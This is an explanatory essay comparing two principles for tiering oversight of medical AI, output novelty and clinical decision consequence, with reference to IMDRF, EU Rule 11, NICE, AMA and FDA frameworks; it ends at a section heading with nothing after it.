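# Should AI oversight be tiered by output novelty or by decision consequence?

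## Two ways to rank AI systems for oversight

Hospitals and regulators sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems into tiers that set how much checking, evidence or approval each system needs. There are two main principles for assigning tiers. Under the first, the tier depends on what a system does to information, so a tool that finds a stored blood result ranks low and a tool that composes new text ranks high. Under the second, which regulators developed for medical devices, the tier depends on what can happen to a patient if a decision based on the output is wrong. A system that calculates drug doses for critically ill patients and administers them unsupervised ranks high under both principles. Other systems rank high under one and low under the other, so the choice of principle determines who checks them and how thoroughly.

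Oversight is tiered because checking takes time and money. In Great Britain, the maker of a medical device in class IIa or above must obtain certification from an outside body. A formal evaluation inside a hospital takes time from clinicians, managers and technical staff. These checks are needed to keep out dangerous tools, but requiring all of them for every tool would hold up harmless ones for years.

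A tier is also a guess about where harm will arise, because someone has to assign it before use, from a description of the product. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, describes how to make that guess in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). It advises categorising software before the maker adds safeguards, so that the category reflects the danger of the product without them. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The probability is harder to estimate for software, and IMDRF found no broad consensus on how to determine the chance that software will fail. It suggests setting that chance to 1 and, where possible, estimating the likelihood of harm from other factors.

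Anyone who follows this advice assumes that a system will fail and ranks it mostly by how bad the failure would be. Ranking by output novelty can then account for some of the likelihood of failure, if systems that add more of their own content make more errors. In that case, the two rankings reflect the likelihood and severity of failure, and multiplying them would give an expected harm.

### Technical function and output novelty

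A system's technical function is what it does to information: retrieve, transcribe, summarise or generate it. Retrieval returns something that already exists, as when a ward computer finds a patient's latest potassium result. Transcription changes the form of the information and is meant to keep all of it. An AI scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts a transcript, note or letter, does this when it types out the conversation. Summarisation keeps only part of the source, as when a program condenses three weeks of intensive care notes into one page for the morning round. Generation produces content that the source did not contain, as when a program reads a consultation and test results and proposes a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned.

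One way to rank AI systems is by output novelty, meaning how much of an output was not already in the source the system received. Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I stopped the water tablets on Tuesday because they made me dizzy." A faithful transcript adds only punctuation. A summary might read "stopped diuretic Tuesday, dizziness", where "diuretic" is a small inference, because patients do not always know which tablet is which. A note that adds "possible low blood pressure on standing" introduces a diagnosis that neither person mentioned. Advice to restart at half the dose and repeat the blood tests in a week is more novel still.

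Real products span the same range. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works through nine examples of what AI scribes can produce. They include a plain transcript, a summary, structured lists of problems and medicines, clinical codes, a drafted discharge letter, and finally "generated insights" and suggested diagnoses. The differences between levels can be small. The coding tool matches codes to conditions that someone named aloud, but a version that also deduced codes from what the speakers implied would be making diagnoses.

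Even among retrieval systems, some do more than match records to a query. In its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states of the European Union, defines "simple search" as the retrieval of information, for instance by matching record labels against search criteria. A search that uses language processing no longer counts as simple if it contributes to a medical purpose. The distinction makes some sense, because interpreting a doctor's question and selecting the "relevant" notes involves a judgement about relevance.

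A system's function, which is set by its design, also does not determine how novel a particular output will be. A summariser may hallucinate, producing content with no basis in the source or in fact. MHRA treats hallucination as a well-known behaviour of generative AI and expects makers to reduce the risk by design before they resort to warnings. Ranking by novelty also misses omissions, where an output leaves out relevant information. A summary that dropped the patient's dizziness would score as less novel than one that reworded it.

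### Decision consequence

Decision consequence is what can happen to a person if a decision based on the output is wrong. The standard account, from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), divides it into two parts.

One part is the significance of the information, meaning how far an output settles a clinical decision. At the lowest level, the output informs but will not trigger immediate or near-term action, as with software that stores old blood pressure readings for a later appointment. At the middle level, the output drives clinical management by guiding the next test or treatment. IMDRF's examples include software that analyses heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm. At the highest level, the output itself treats or diagnoses, and action follows immediately or soon after. Software that reads brain scans in acute stroke belongs here because treatment depends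 on whether the cause is a clot or a bleed.

The other part is the seriousness of the situation. A situation is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious situation, the disease typically progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, and a correct diagnosis is important to avoid unnecessary procedures or lasting damage. Non-serious situations involve conditions that develop slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

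These levels depend on more than the disease. IMDRF notes that time pressure in a critical situation can affect a user's ability to reflect on the output, whereas a user with more time has a chance to notice a bad recommendation. For the same reason, it raises a serious situation to critical when lay people will use the software without specialist support. Together, the two parts give four risk categories. The software's technology does not affect its category, so a program that generates its answer ranks the same as one that looks it up if clinicians use the answer in the same way.

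*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hospital care. It sorts uses into three tiers by the harm a wrong output could do, whether staff could reverse the resulting decision, and how much judgement a clinician needs to use the output safely. The lowest tier includes drafting discharge summaries and preparing exam material for trainees. The middle tier includes summarising a complex patient's case for the ward round. The highest tier includes drug dosing, ventilator settings and triage, which the framework would confine to governed research or controlled pilots.

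This order differs from the ladder of functions. Writing exam questions is generation, yet it ranks lowest, below the ward-round summary, which is a less novel kind of output. Two summaries can be in different tiers because staff use them for different things. The six authors chose these placements by discussion among themselves and describe them as clinically reasoned proposals that still lack empirical validation.

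### An allergy list and a leaflet

Two simple tools show how far the rankings can diverge. One fetches a patient's allergy list in an emergency department. It returns a stored record and adds nothing, so it ranks lowest on output novelty. But it could return the list of another patient with the same name, or an old copy that lacks last year's reaction to penicillin. The patient may be unconscious and unable to object, and the doctor has minutes to choose an antibiotic. The wrong one can kill. The situation is critical, and the list guides immediate treatment.

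The other tool writes a leaflet on sleep habits for a hospital waiting room. Every sentence is new, which puts the tool at the top of the novelty ladder. If the leaflet gives poor advice about naps, some readers will sleep badly for a while, but they have plenty of time to ask someone about it. The output at most informs, and the situation is non-serious.

A hospital that ranks AI systems by technical function will therefore examine the leaflet writer closely and approve the allergy tool with little review. Ranking by decision consequence would reverse this, which seems a better use of the hospital's time.

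Defenders of the functional ranking reply that a tester can list beforehand the few ways the allergy tool can fail, such as using the wrong patient's record, an outdated copy, or a record with a missing entry. Testers can't do this for a text generator, which might one day tell readers to double their dose of sleeping pills. The leaflet's low rating is justified only as long as the text sticks to bedtimes and coffee.

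### Medical devices and intended purpose

In law, a ranking by consequence applies only to medical devices. UK regulations define a medical device as an instrument, software or other article intended for use on human beings for purposes such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease. Whether a product qualifies therefore depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer claims for it in labelling, instructions and promotion. MDCG lists fitness apps among software with no medical purpose, but it counts a smartwatch app as a medical device if the maker intends it to detect irregular heartbeats and alert the wearer, even though both could run on the same watch. MHRA does not accept a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" when the website or sales presentation implies the opposite.

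Regulators apply the definition in two steps. They first decide whether a product is a medical device (qualification), then assign the device to a risk class (classification). In Britain and the EU, the classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III.

EU medical device law applies the two ranking principles at different steps. Qualification, which decides whether software counts as a medical device, depends on technical function. Under the flowchart in the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?*, software falls outside device law if its only actions on data are storage, archiving, communication or simple search. MDCG states expressly that the risk of harm to patients is not a criterion for qualification. Consequence matters only at classification, where the class of decision-support software rises with the harm a wrong decision could do.

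If the allergy tool performs only a simple search, the functional test excludes it, and regulators never consider what a wrong list would do. The leaflet writer is excluded by a different test, because a general leaflet does not act for the benefit of an individual patient. It would probably be excluded in the United States too. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* reports that the legal definition of a device excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease.

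Small additions can change whether a tool counts as a medical device, and the result can differ between jurisdictions. Suppose the allergy tool also warned a doctor who was about to prescribe penicillin. MDCG counts a program as a medical device if it analyses a patient's record to recommend therapy and flag possible drug interactions, so the warning could well bring the tool under EU device law. CITI Program, a training provider, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drug–allergy alerts as an example of decision support that can stay outside device regulation.

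The American entrance works on mixed principles. Under the four criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software stays outside device law if it

- does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
- displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- supports health professionals or gives them recommendations;
- lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

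The first two criteria concern the input, and the rest concern the output's role in a decision. FDA also considers urgency. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but a program with the same functions that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains under its oversight.

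### Three tests for a tiering scheme

If a tier is a forecast of harm, systems in high tiers should prove more dangerous than systems in low ones. This is hard to test because high-tier systems also receive more scrutiny, which is supposed to prevent harm. If the scheme worked perfectly, every tier might show the same low level of harm, because harm is recorded after safeguards are in place, while the tier describes the system without them.

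**Can people apply it consistently?** Two assessors who read the same product description should choose the same tier. IMDRF acknowledges that assigning categories is difficult because technologies, terminology and national systems vary, and it does not prescribe a single correct category for any device. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a British professional body, raises a related concern that MHRA's reliance on intended purpose could subject similar technologies to different rules because of how companies market them. Whether that is inconsistent depends on what the scheme is meant to rank, since two assessors could agree completely on each product's declared use and still treat near-identical software differently.

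A scheme can rank every system within its scope correctly and still leave out the systems that hurt people. The allergy tool is one such omission. General-purpose models may be a larger one, because they are built for many tasks and an assessor has no declared clinical use to work from. Devanand and colleagues report that clinicians already use large language models informally in intensive care.

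## The case for tiering by what the system does to information

A general-purpose model has no declared clinical use, but a doctor who pastes a clinic letter into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version is using it as a summariser, whether or not its maker ever mentioned medicine. Much of the appeal of ranking by technical function is that a system's function doesn't depend on how its maker describes it. An assessor can find out what a system does by reading its design and trying it out, while a manufacturer can change the intended purpose by rewording a brochure, without changing what the system does.

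Auditors can also check a system's function directly, by giving it a known record and comparing the output with the input. Someone else can repeat the test after an update to see whether the system has started doing something new. Neither has to guess how clinicians will use the result. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US doctors use to report their services, sorts medical AI by its output for similar reasons. In *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the AMA calls its categories "technology-agnostic and output-based" and argues that precise, stable terms help physicians understand how much clinical oversight an algorithm needs.

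Function also affects how people can check an output. To check a retrieved potassium result, a nurse opens the laboratory record and compares two numbers. A transcript takes longer because someone has to play the recording, but the recording settles any dispute. A summary needs two passes through the notes, one to confirm that they support each statement and one to find anything important the summary left out. If a program proposes a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, no source can confirm it, so the reviewer has to weigh the evidence afresh and may need another test. Since a tier sets how much checking a system needs, it makes sense to consider how hard the checking is. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026), an essay by academics in Türkiye, also makes verifiability against a known source the first of its four conditions for trusting a language model.

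This argument holds only while the source still exists. A hospital that deletes its recordings after a day can check an old transcript only against the memories of the people who were in the room.

Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025) add in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* that the type of output indicates what harm to expect and who could prevent it. Their framework underlies a recommended practice from IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards. They object to tiering risk by area of application, which critics consider too broad in some places and too narrow in others. For example, a label such as "AI in intensive care" would cover both a drug-dose calculator and a program that schedules staff.

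### Output types and billing codes

A pure ranking by function would put retrieval in the lowest tier, followed by transcription, summarising and generation. The schemes from the IEEE group, the AMA, the Turkish academics and Britain's health technology assessors all sort, or once sorted, systems by function or type of output. None uses those four tiers, though some produce a similar order in places. European device law comes closest in effect, but its functional test has only two tiers.

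Tong and colleagues divide outputs into four types:

- perception-level information, which people treat as something they have seen or heard, such as a synthetic photograph;
- knowledge-level information, such as a factual answer or a summary;
- decisions and action plans, such as advice to take a particular medicine;
- control tokens, such as passwords and commands that operate a system directly.

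The types roughly follow the path from perceiving something to acting on it, but the framework does not rank them. Each has its own main concern: authenticity for synthetic media, accuracy for knowledge, safety and fairness for decisions, and security for control tokens. An answer that a model copied from a document and one it composed unaided would both be knowledge-level, so the scheme doesn't separate functions that a novelty ranking is meant to separate. Tong and colleagues also accept that one output can contain several types. A discharge letter that states a diagnosis and recommends a dose contains both knowledge and a plan.

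The AMA's scheme has three categories, which its coding panel revised in May 2026. Under *CPT Appendix S*, software is assistive if it provides clinically relevant data without interpreting anything or deriving a score or classification. Augmentative software produces a measure that is "qualitatively different than the input". Autonomous software interprets the data independently and reaches a conclusion.

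The middle category, augmentative, comes close to a definition of output novelty. It excludes adding, averaging and measuring, so a program that averages a week of blood pressure readings does not qualify, but one that converts them into a validated risk score could. The evidence a developer should provide also depends on novelty. The developer should show that the software's output matches an equivalent measure clinicians already use or, if none exists, that the output affects how clinicians manage patients. However, "novel" here means new to medicine, not merely absent from the source.

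Autonomous software has three levels, ranked by how much control the doctor has handed over. At Level I, a doctor must decide whether to implement the software's recommendation. At Level II, the software implements it unless a doctor cancels the action in time. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues until a doctor intervenes. The recommendation could be word for word the same at all three levels, so novelty can't explain the order.

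Appendix S guides the wording of billing codes and does not assign risk tiers. The AMA counts 43 codes that follow the taxonomy, up from one in 2021. It also reports that after four years of applications, applicants and reviewers needed clearer boundaries between the categories, particularly between assistive and augmentative software. This partly undermines the claim that a system's function is easy to see. The definitions also suit scores and classifications better than free text, such as a drafted referral letter, which is hard to categorize.

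### From drafts to evidence claims

The four-tier scheme in *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* sorts the text that language models produce by the kind of statement it contains and attaches a check to each kind.

| Tier | Output | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft or summary | A referral letter assembled from the patient's record | A clinician reviews it before sending |
| 2 | Reminder or checklist item | A note that a patient on long-term steroids has had no bone density scan | A traceable source and a log of whether the clinician acted |
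| 3 | Hypothesis or suggestion | Possible diagnoses for an unexplained lung disease | Independent clinical validation and a written reason for accepting or rejecting it |
| 4 | Evidence claim | A statement that a specific interaction rules out combining two drugs | A citation to primary evidence and a formal audit by the institution |

These tiers rank statements by how much authority a reader is likely to give them. A doctor will treat a suggested diagnosis as something to consider, but may treat a contraindication as settled. The order matches a ranking by novelty until the top two tiers, where a drug interaction ranks above a list of possible diagnoses. The interaction could be less novel than the list, since a program could copy it word for word from a reference book.

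The essay orders the tiers this way because a language model can write a sentence that reads like a clinical guideline without any of the evidence review behind a real one. It cites a test in which 20 models accepted false medical information 31.7% of the time, and 46.1% of the time when the same claims appeared in the formal language of discharge notes. The test supports this reasoning only indirectly, because it measured what models accept in their prompts, while the tiers concern what clinicians accept from models.

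A hospital's AI governance committee assigns the tier before anyone uses the tool, based on its intended use and the highest-risk output it could produce. The scheme therefore still depends on intended purpose, although the hospital defines that purpose instead of the manufacturer. The committee also has to define what moves an interaction to a higher tier. One trigger is a change in content, as when a drafting tool writes that a drug "is contraindicated with" another. Another is a clinician's question, such as asking a summariser which diagnosis fits the symptoms. The third is a change in the model's behaviour, for example if it starts producing unrequested diagnoses while writing notes. The checks for the highest tier reached apply to the whole interaction.

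These triggers suit general-purpose models, which can change function from one sentence to the next. They also require a person or another program to reliably notice the change while a clinic is running. In the essay's example, a system that suggests diagnoses issues a drug interaction alert, and a junior clinician changes the patient's medication without verifying it. An automatic flag is supposed to prevent this. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* offers no measurements of how well such a flag would work, and it describes the tiers as proposals that need empirical testing before adoption.

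### NICE's move from function to purpose

Britain has more experience with functional tiers. In 2018, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service, worked with Public Health England, NHS England and others to develop the *Evidence Standards Framework for Digital Health Technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021, *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies*). The March 2019 version classified products "by function" and grouped the functions into evidence tiers.

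The amount of evidence required varied widely between tiers. The law firm Covington, in *NICE adopts evidence standards for the development and assessment of digital health* (2018), reported that a plausible mode of action could be enough in tier 1 if people in the field considered it useful and relevant. For tier 3b, the best-practice standard was one or more high-quality randomised trials in a setting relevant to British care. Putting a product in the wrong tier could therefore add years of work for a company, or let it skip a trial that it should have run.

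When researchers classified 76 apps from the NHS Apps Library, the coders disagreed about the right tier for 34 of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some apps matched several tiers and others matched none. Ambiguous app descriptions caused some of the disagreements, and access to the software's design might have resolved those. It would not have helped with apps that had several functions, or with ambiguities in the tiers themselves.

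NICE began revising its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) in June 2021, partly to align it with regulation then in development and partly in response to a user survey. Since August 2022, the framework has classified products by intended purpose. Tier A contains services that save money or staff time, tier B contains messaging, health diaries and general healthy-living advice, and tier C contains most regulated medical devices. The groups within tier C follow IMDRF's levels for the significance of information. The seriousness of the patient's situation affects the evidence NICE asks for, but not the product's group.

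NICE no longer uses function as the organising principle for its tiers, but it still uses function to place systems in the lower ones. An electronic prescribing system stays in tier A only if it gives no advice about individual patients and highlights no contraindications. A symptom diary leaves tier B if it automatically shares entries with professionals to inform care. General help with sleep habits, like the waiting-room leaflet, belongs in tier B, while personalised guidance on healthy living belongs in tier C.

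The framework is voluntary for the health service bodies that buy digital products. As of May 2026, NICE's *Digital health* page still directed companies to it.

### A functional test at the entrance to EU device law

The functional test in EU device law is one of five questions that MDCG sets for manufacturers in the June 2025 revision of its guidance:

1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it drive or influence the use of one? If so, device law covers it by another route.
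3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate, simply search or losslessly compress it?
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it meet the definition of medical device software, which requires a medical purpose?

The third question is the functional test. If the answer is no, the product is not a device. If the answer is yes, the remaining questions still apply, so creating new information does not by itself make software a device.

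The mention of lossless compression matters because this method lets a computer reconstruct the original data exactly, so it neither adds nor removes anything. A summary fails that standard even if every sentence in it is true, because nobody could rebuild the notes from it. Under the European test, this loss is a reason to look further, while a novelty ranking doesn't account for it.

MDCG also classes speech-to-text systems as communication systems, which do not normally qualify as devices, so plain transcription belongs with retrieval in the lower tier. Laboratory systems can stay there too if they only convert units, calculate averages, plot results or compare them with limits set by the user, because, MDCG explains, the results are readable and understandable without the software. The AMA also excludes averages from its augmentative category, so two organisations with very different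 aims have set almost the same boundary. Both treat simple arithmetic, which a person could easily reproduce, as a way of presenting data.

The test depends partly on what manufacturers say. The exception for searches that use language processing, which is absent from the 2019 MDCG text, depends on whether the search contributes to a medical purpose, so two identical search tools could get different answers at the third step. The guidance is also not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the law.

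The functional test thus determines which products enter a system based on consequence, and it excludes more than the allergy tool. MDCG's examples of systems that are not medical devices include one that ambulance crews use to store electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and send them to a doctor elsewhere. Another stores and transfers vital signs and clinical observations in intensive care. A late electrocardiogram, or one from the wrong patient, could delay treatment for a heart attack, but that risk does not affect whether the system qualifies as a medical device.

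By contrast, an ambulance module that creates new treatment information for the crew is a device, as is an intensive care module that generates alarms. A reasonable case for this boundary is that engineers can test, without a clinical study, whether a file arrives promptly, intact and under the right name. Other legislation may apply to the excluded systems. But neither point is evidence that a failed transfer would do little harm.

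### Documentation first, evidence retrieval fourth

The novelty order also breaks down when clinicians decide which tools to introduce first. Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, propose five phases for health services:

1. documentation and summaries;
2. operational efficiency, including rosters, bed management and radiology workflow;
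3. quality and safety improvement;
4. support for clinical decisions, including evidence retrieval, diagnosis and personalised treatment;
5. tools that help laypeople assess and manage their own health.

Here, tools that draft consultation notes, discharge summaries and easier-to-read consent forms come first, and tools that retrieve medical evidence don't come until the fourth phase. A ranking by function would put retrieval before writing. The phases are ordered by increasing patient risk, complexity and effort, and by decreasing technical maturity and evidence of safety. Documentation goes first because paperwork is a heavy burden, the tools are relatively mature, and they mainly improve administration. Evidence retrieval goes later because clinicians use the results to decide what to do.

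The second half of this reversal is less clear. The retrieval tools in phase 4 also screen the literature and combine findings into an answer with references, so they summarise and generate as well as search. Scott and colleagues note that language models still have limited ability to judge whether a clinical trial is biased. A defender of functional tiers could therefore accept the late phase. Phase 1 is harder to explain, because a letter composed from a conversation contains more new text than a list of journal articles but comes three phases earlier.

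The phases also don't consistently match the consequences of the decisions involved. Phase 1 allows scribes that point out gaps in a patient's history or overlooked test results during the consultation, which could change the diagnosis. Phase 2 includes patient triage and automated image interpretation. Yet Scott and colleagues suggest that tools in the first two phases could take a fast route to approval, with observational studies or checks after deployment. NICE places triage based on individual patient data in tier C, and Devanand and colleagues put triage in their highest tier for intensive care. The five phases make more sense as an order for introducing technology, where convenience and readiness count, than as a ranking of danger.

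They also draw on an uneven literature. The review searched for articles published up to August 2024 and found few real-world implementations in several areas. Its sources included 42 reviews of clinical decision-making and 16 of documentation, so a lack of academic interest does not explain why decision support comes later.

### Adding the stakes locally

The strongest objection, as the allergy tool and the leaflet writer illustrate, is that a system's function does not show what is at stake. Software that sends an electrocardiogram from an ambulance even does the same thing to information as an email program that sends out the canteen menu.

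Supporters of functional tiers can reply that the hospital should judge the stakes, because it knows more about the patient than the manufacturer does. It knows whether a summary will go to a clinic next month or to a surgeon in ten minutes, and whether anyone on the night shift has time to read the original notes. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* requires someone to assess what could go wrong if an output is incorrect and whether staff could reverse the resulting decision. A misdirected referral letter is easy to correct, while an inappropriate treatment may not be. Scott and colleagues would have every generative tool clinically validated with local data, even if a regulator had already approved it.

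This division of labour is attractive because the function changes little from place to place and would need only one central assessment, while each hospital would judge the stakes where it uses the tool. Local assessment would also cover the ambulance system that European device law excludes, provided that the ambulance service carried it out. A local review cannot supply all the evidence that device law would require from the manufacturer, but it can prevent unsafe uses or add a second check.

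Many health services lack the staff to do this. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that some could not evaluate every tool they want to use, and favour more centralised evaluation for widely used or high-risk ones. For clinics with few resources, *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* recommends using only Tiers 1 and 2 unless a referral centre or health authority can help with the rest. At a minimum, staff would record whether someone had reviewed each output. But Tier 1 includes summaries, and a summary that omits a penicillin allergy can be lethal. If a clinic cannot judge the stakes itself, this fallback again restricts its tools by function rather than by the harm an error could cause.

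## The case for tiering by clinical consequence

A penicillin allergy missing from a patient's record is dangerous because a clinician may then prescribe penicillin. Tiering by decision consequence bases the level of oversight on that possible prescription, regardless of how the software produced its output.

The standard method is still IMDRF's 2014 framework, which lists 16 factors that can raise or lower the danger of medical software, including the patient's frailty, the complexity of the clinical model and the user's ability to notice a mistake. A maker's statement of intended purpose reveals only some of these, so IMDRF based its categories on two broad factors that the statement can cover: the significance of the information and the seriousness of the situation. The other factors affect how carefully a maker should design and test a product, but not its category.

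### The nine-cell table

The 2014 table combines the three levels of significance with the three levels of seriousness. IMDRF judges seriousness by how fragile the patients are, whether they need major treatment, and how fast the disease progresses. It also counts harm to public health, so software that screens for a pandemic pathogen ranks as high as software that diagnoses an acute stroke.

| Situation | Informs clinical management | Drives clinical management | Treats or diagnoses |
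|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Category I means low impact and Category IV very high impact. If each factor is scored from 1 (informs, non-serious) to 3 (treats or diagnoses, critical), the category in the table is the sum of the two scores minus 2, except that 0 counts as Category I.

A one-step increase in seriousness therefore offsets a one-step decrease in significance. Software that treats a minor ailment and software that lists options for a patient close to death are both in Category II. This trade-off is a judgement, and another committee could reasonably have given more weight to the risk of death.

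The category also depends on the maker's description of the product. If the description covers several situations, the most serious one sets the category. A program keeps its own category when it becomes a module in a larger system. The maker should reconsider the category after any change that alters the description. The categories impose no legal duties by themselves.

### Stroke scans, insulin doses and a reference tool

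The clearest case is software that distinguishes a clot from a bleed on brain scans in acute stroke. A clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient with a bleed, and clinicians have little time to check the output, so the software diagnoses in a critical situation and belongs in Category IV.

A second tool calculates how much insulin a person with diabetes should inject before a meal, based on the carbohydrates in the food, their blood glucose and the exercise they expect to do. IMDRF treats this as an aid to treatment in a serious situation, which makes it Category II. But many people with diabetes work out their doses alone, and the framework's stricter rule for unsupported lay users would put the calculator in Category III. The example also assumes that treatment is not time-critical, which is generous because an overdose of insulin can leave someone unconscious within hours.

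A reference tool's category depends on what it does with a question. A plain searchable database with no medical purpose is not a medical device in this framework, so a digital textbook gets no category. A tool that lists treatment options for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, informs a decision in a critical situation and belongs in Category II. It would stay there even if doctors mostly used it for eczema, because its most serious declared use determines the category. If it named one antibiotic to start now, it would be driving treatment and would move up to Category III.

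Some of the framework's placements are surprising. Sound therapy for tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, is in Category III because it treats a condition IMDRF regards as serious. Software that sends a ventilated patient's carbon dioxide readings to a central store is in Category I because IMDRF assumes nobody will act on the stored readings soon.

IMDRF also appears to misplace one of its own examples. It lists a risk score for stroke and heart disease under the criterion for informing decisions in a critical situation, but its explanation describes a condition that is not usually time-critical, which fits a serious situation better. The score could still fall in Category II under another criterion. But if the people who wrote the table could misplace a product in it, two hospital assessors may well disagree about where a product belongs.

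### The 2025 supplement

The 2025 document on software risk left the table in place. In it, IMDRF instead sets out what assessors should know about a product before they apply the table or any national system of classes. It sorts these features into four groups:

- the medical problem, including the purpose, the state of the disease and the patients;
- the context of use, including the user, the setting, the timing and the output's role in care;
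- the software's function, including the type of output, the source of the input, the degree of autonomy and how far users can understand the reasoning;
- the management of changes, including whether the software updates itself and how corrections reach its users.

The third group brings technical function back into the assessment. It separates clinical interpretations, such as a diagnosis or a recommended dose, from workflow recommendations, such as a choice of scan, and from data, such as the measured volume of an organ. A method's transparency had no effect on the category in 2014, but it is now among the features that can affect an assessor's view of the risk. However, IMDRF offers no formula for turning the features into a category and warns that they can interact and carry unequal weight, so this fuller assessment of the product gives a less definite answer.

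The extra detail can reveal a difference in risk between two similar programs that relieve pain by giving patients a therapeutic experience. The first accompanies painkillers for people having chemotherapy, and the second is for people with arthritis who cannot take other pain relief. IMDRF suggests that the second could be riskier because its patients have no alternative if it fails. The 2014 table does not account for this difference and might even rank the first program higher, since cancer is the more serious disease.

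Another example is a program that searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows doctors only the patients above a risk threshold. A doctor reviews every patient it flags, but nobody reviews the rest. IMDRF still considers the risks fairly low, because the condition is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same design would be much more worrying in a sepsis alarm.

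### Rule 11 in European law

EU law ranks software that qualifies as a medical device by consequence, under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

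*Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), by COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products, explains how a device's class affects its oversight. Every device must meet the same general safety and performance requirements, but only makers of class I devices can certify themselves. Makers of higher-class devices must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The class also affects how often that body samples the technical documents and how often the maker reports to the authorities. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation.

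Rule 11 leaves very little software in class I. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), the law firm Baker McKenzie highlights the rule's effect on most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, objects that the rule multiplies costs for small app developers and university spin-offs. It also argues that fairly harmless software can end up in class III, because classification depends only on how severe or lasting the damage could be.

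The insulin calculator illustrates this objection. A wrong dose can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put the calculator in class III with the stroke program, although IMDRF placed it two categories lower. But the old European rules were too lenient. The Johner Institute notes that software that calculated doses of cell-killing cancer drugs could be in class I under those rules.

### The proposed rewrite

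The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) sets out a new Rule 11 that uses the terms of the 2014 table. The classes would be roughly as follows.

| Situation | Informs clinical management | Drives clinical management | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | I or IIa | I or IIa | IIa |

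The bottom row is uncertain because the text assigns class IIa to software for a condition "in a non-serious situation" without specifying whether this covers all such software. If it covers only software that itself treats or diagnoses, as the other rows suggest, low-stakes decision support falls into class I. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reads the proposal this way in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*.

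If the phrase covers all device software, none is left in class I. COCIR fears this outcome, and points out that when several parts of the rule fit, the highest class applies. *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, also concludes that almost all device software would remain in class IIa or above. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission wanted to match classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high, but on the stricter reading the text would do little for the simplest products.

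COCIR also objects to the words "inform" and "drive". Since the intended purpose determines the class, a company could get a lower class than a rival with a nearly identical product by saying that its own product "informs" doctors' decisions rather than "drives" them. The objection is sound, but COCIR overstates it by placing the problem at the boundary of class I. Under the proposed wording, changing "drive" to "inform" lowers the class only in critical situations, from IIb to IIa, and both classes require a notified body. A company would gain more by describing the patient's condition as non-serious.

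COCIR would replace the distinction with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. Software for critical or serious situations would be in class IIa with oversight. Without it, the class would be III for critical situations and IIb for serious ones. Software for non-serious situations would always be in class I. The stroke program would therefore drop from class III to IIa if a specialist reviewed its results. The insulin calculator would be in class IIb or III when patients use it alone, which is higher than the stroke program with specialist review.

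That order makes some sense, because nobody else checks the patient's calculations. It also suits an association whose members sell imaging software to hospitals. Under the new test, makers would still have an incentive to choose their words carefully, because the class would depend on whether they intend professionals to oversee the output.

The proposal is not yet law, so the current Rule 11 applies until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text. In June 2026, the Council reported in *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) that national delegations welcomed the proposal's aims but needed to do more work before agreeing on a common position. The Parliament's public health committee has since approved its own version, which largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS in *EU Parliament's public health committee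 approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The outcome matters more for AI than for other software, because the proposal would also limit how far the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices, so oversight of AI in those devices would depend more on device law.

### The American tests

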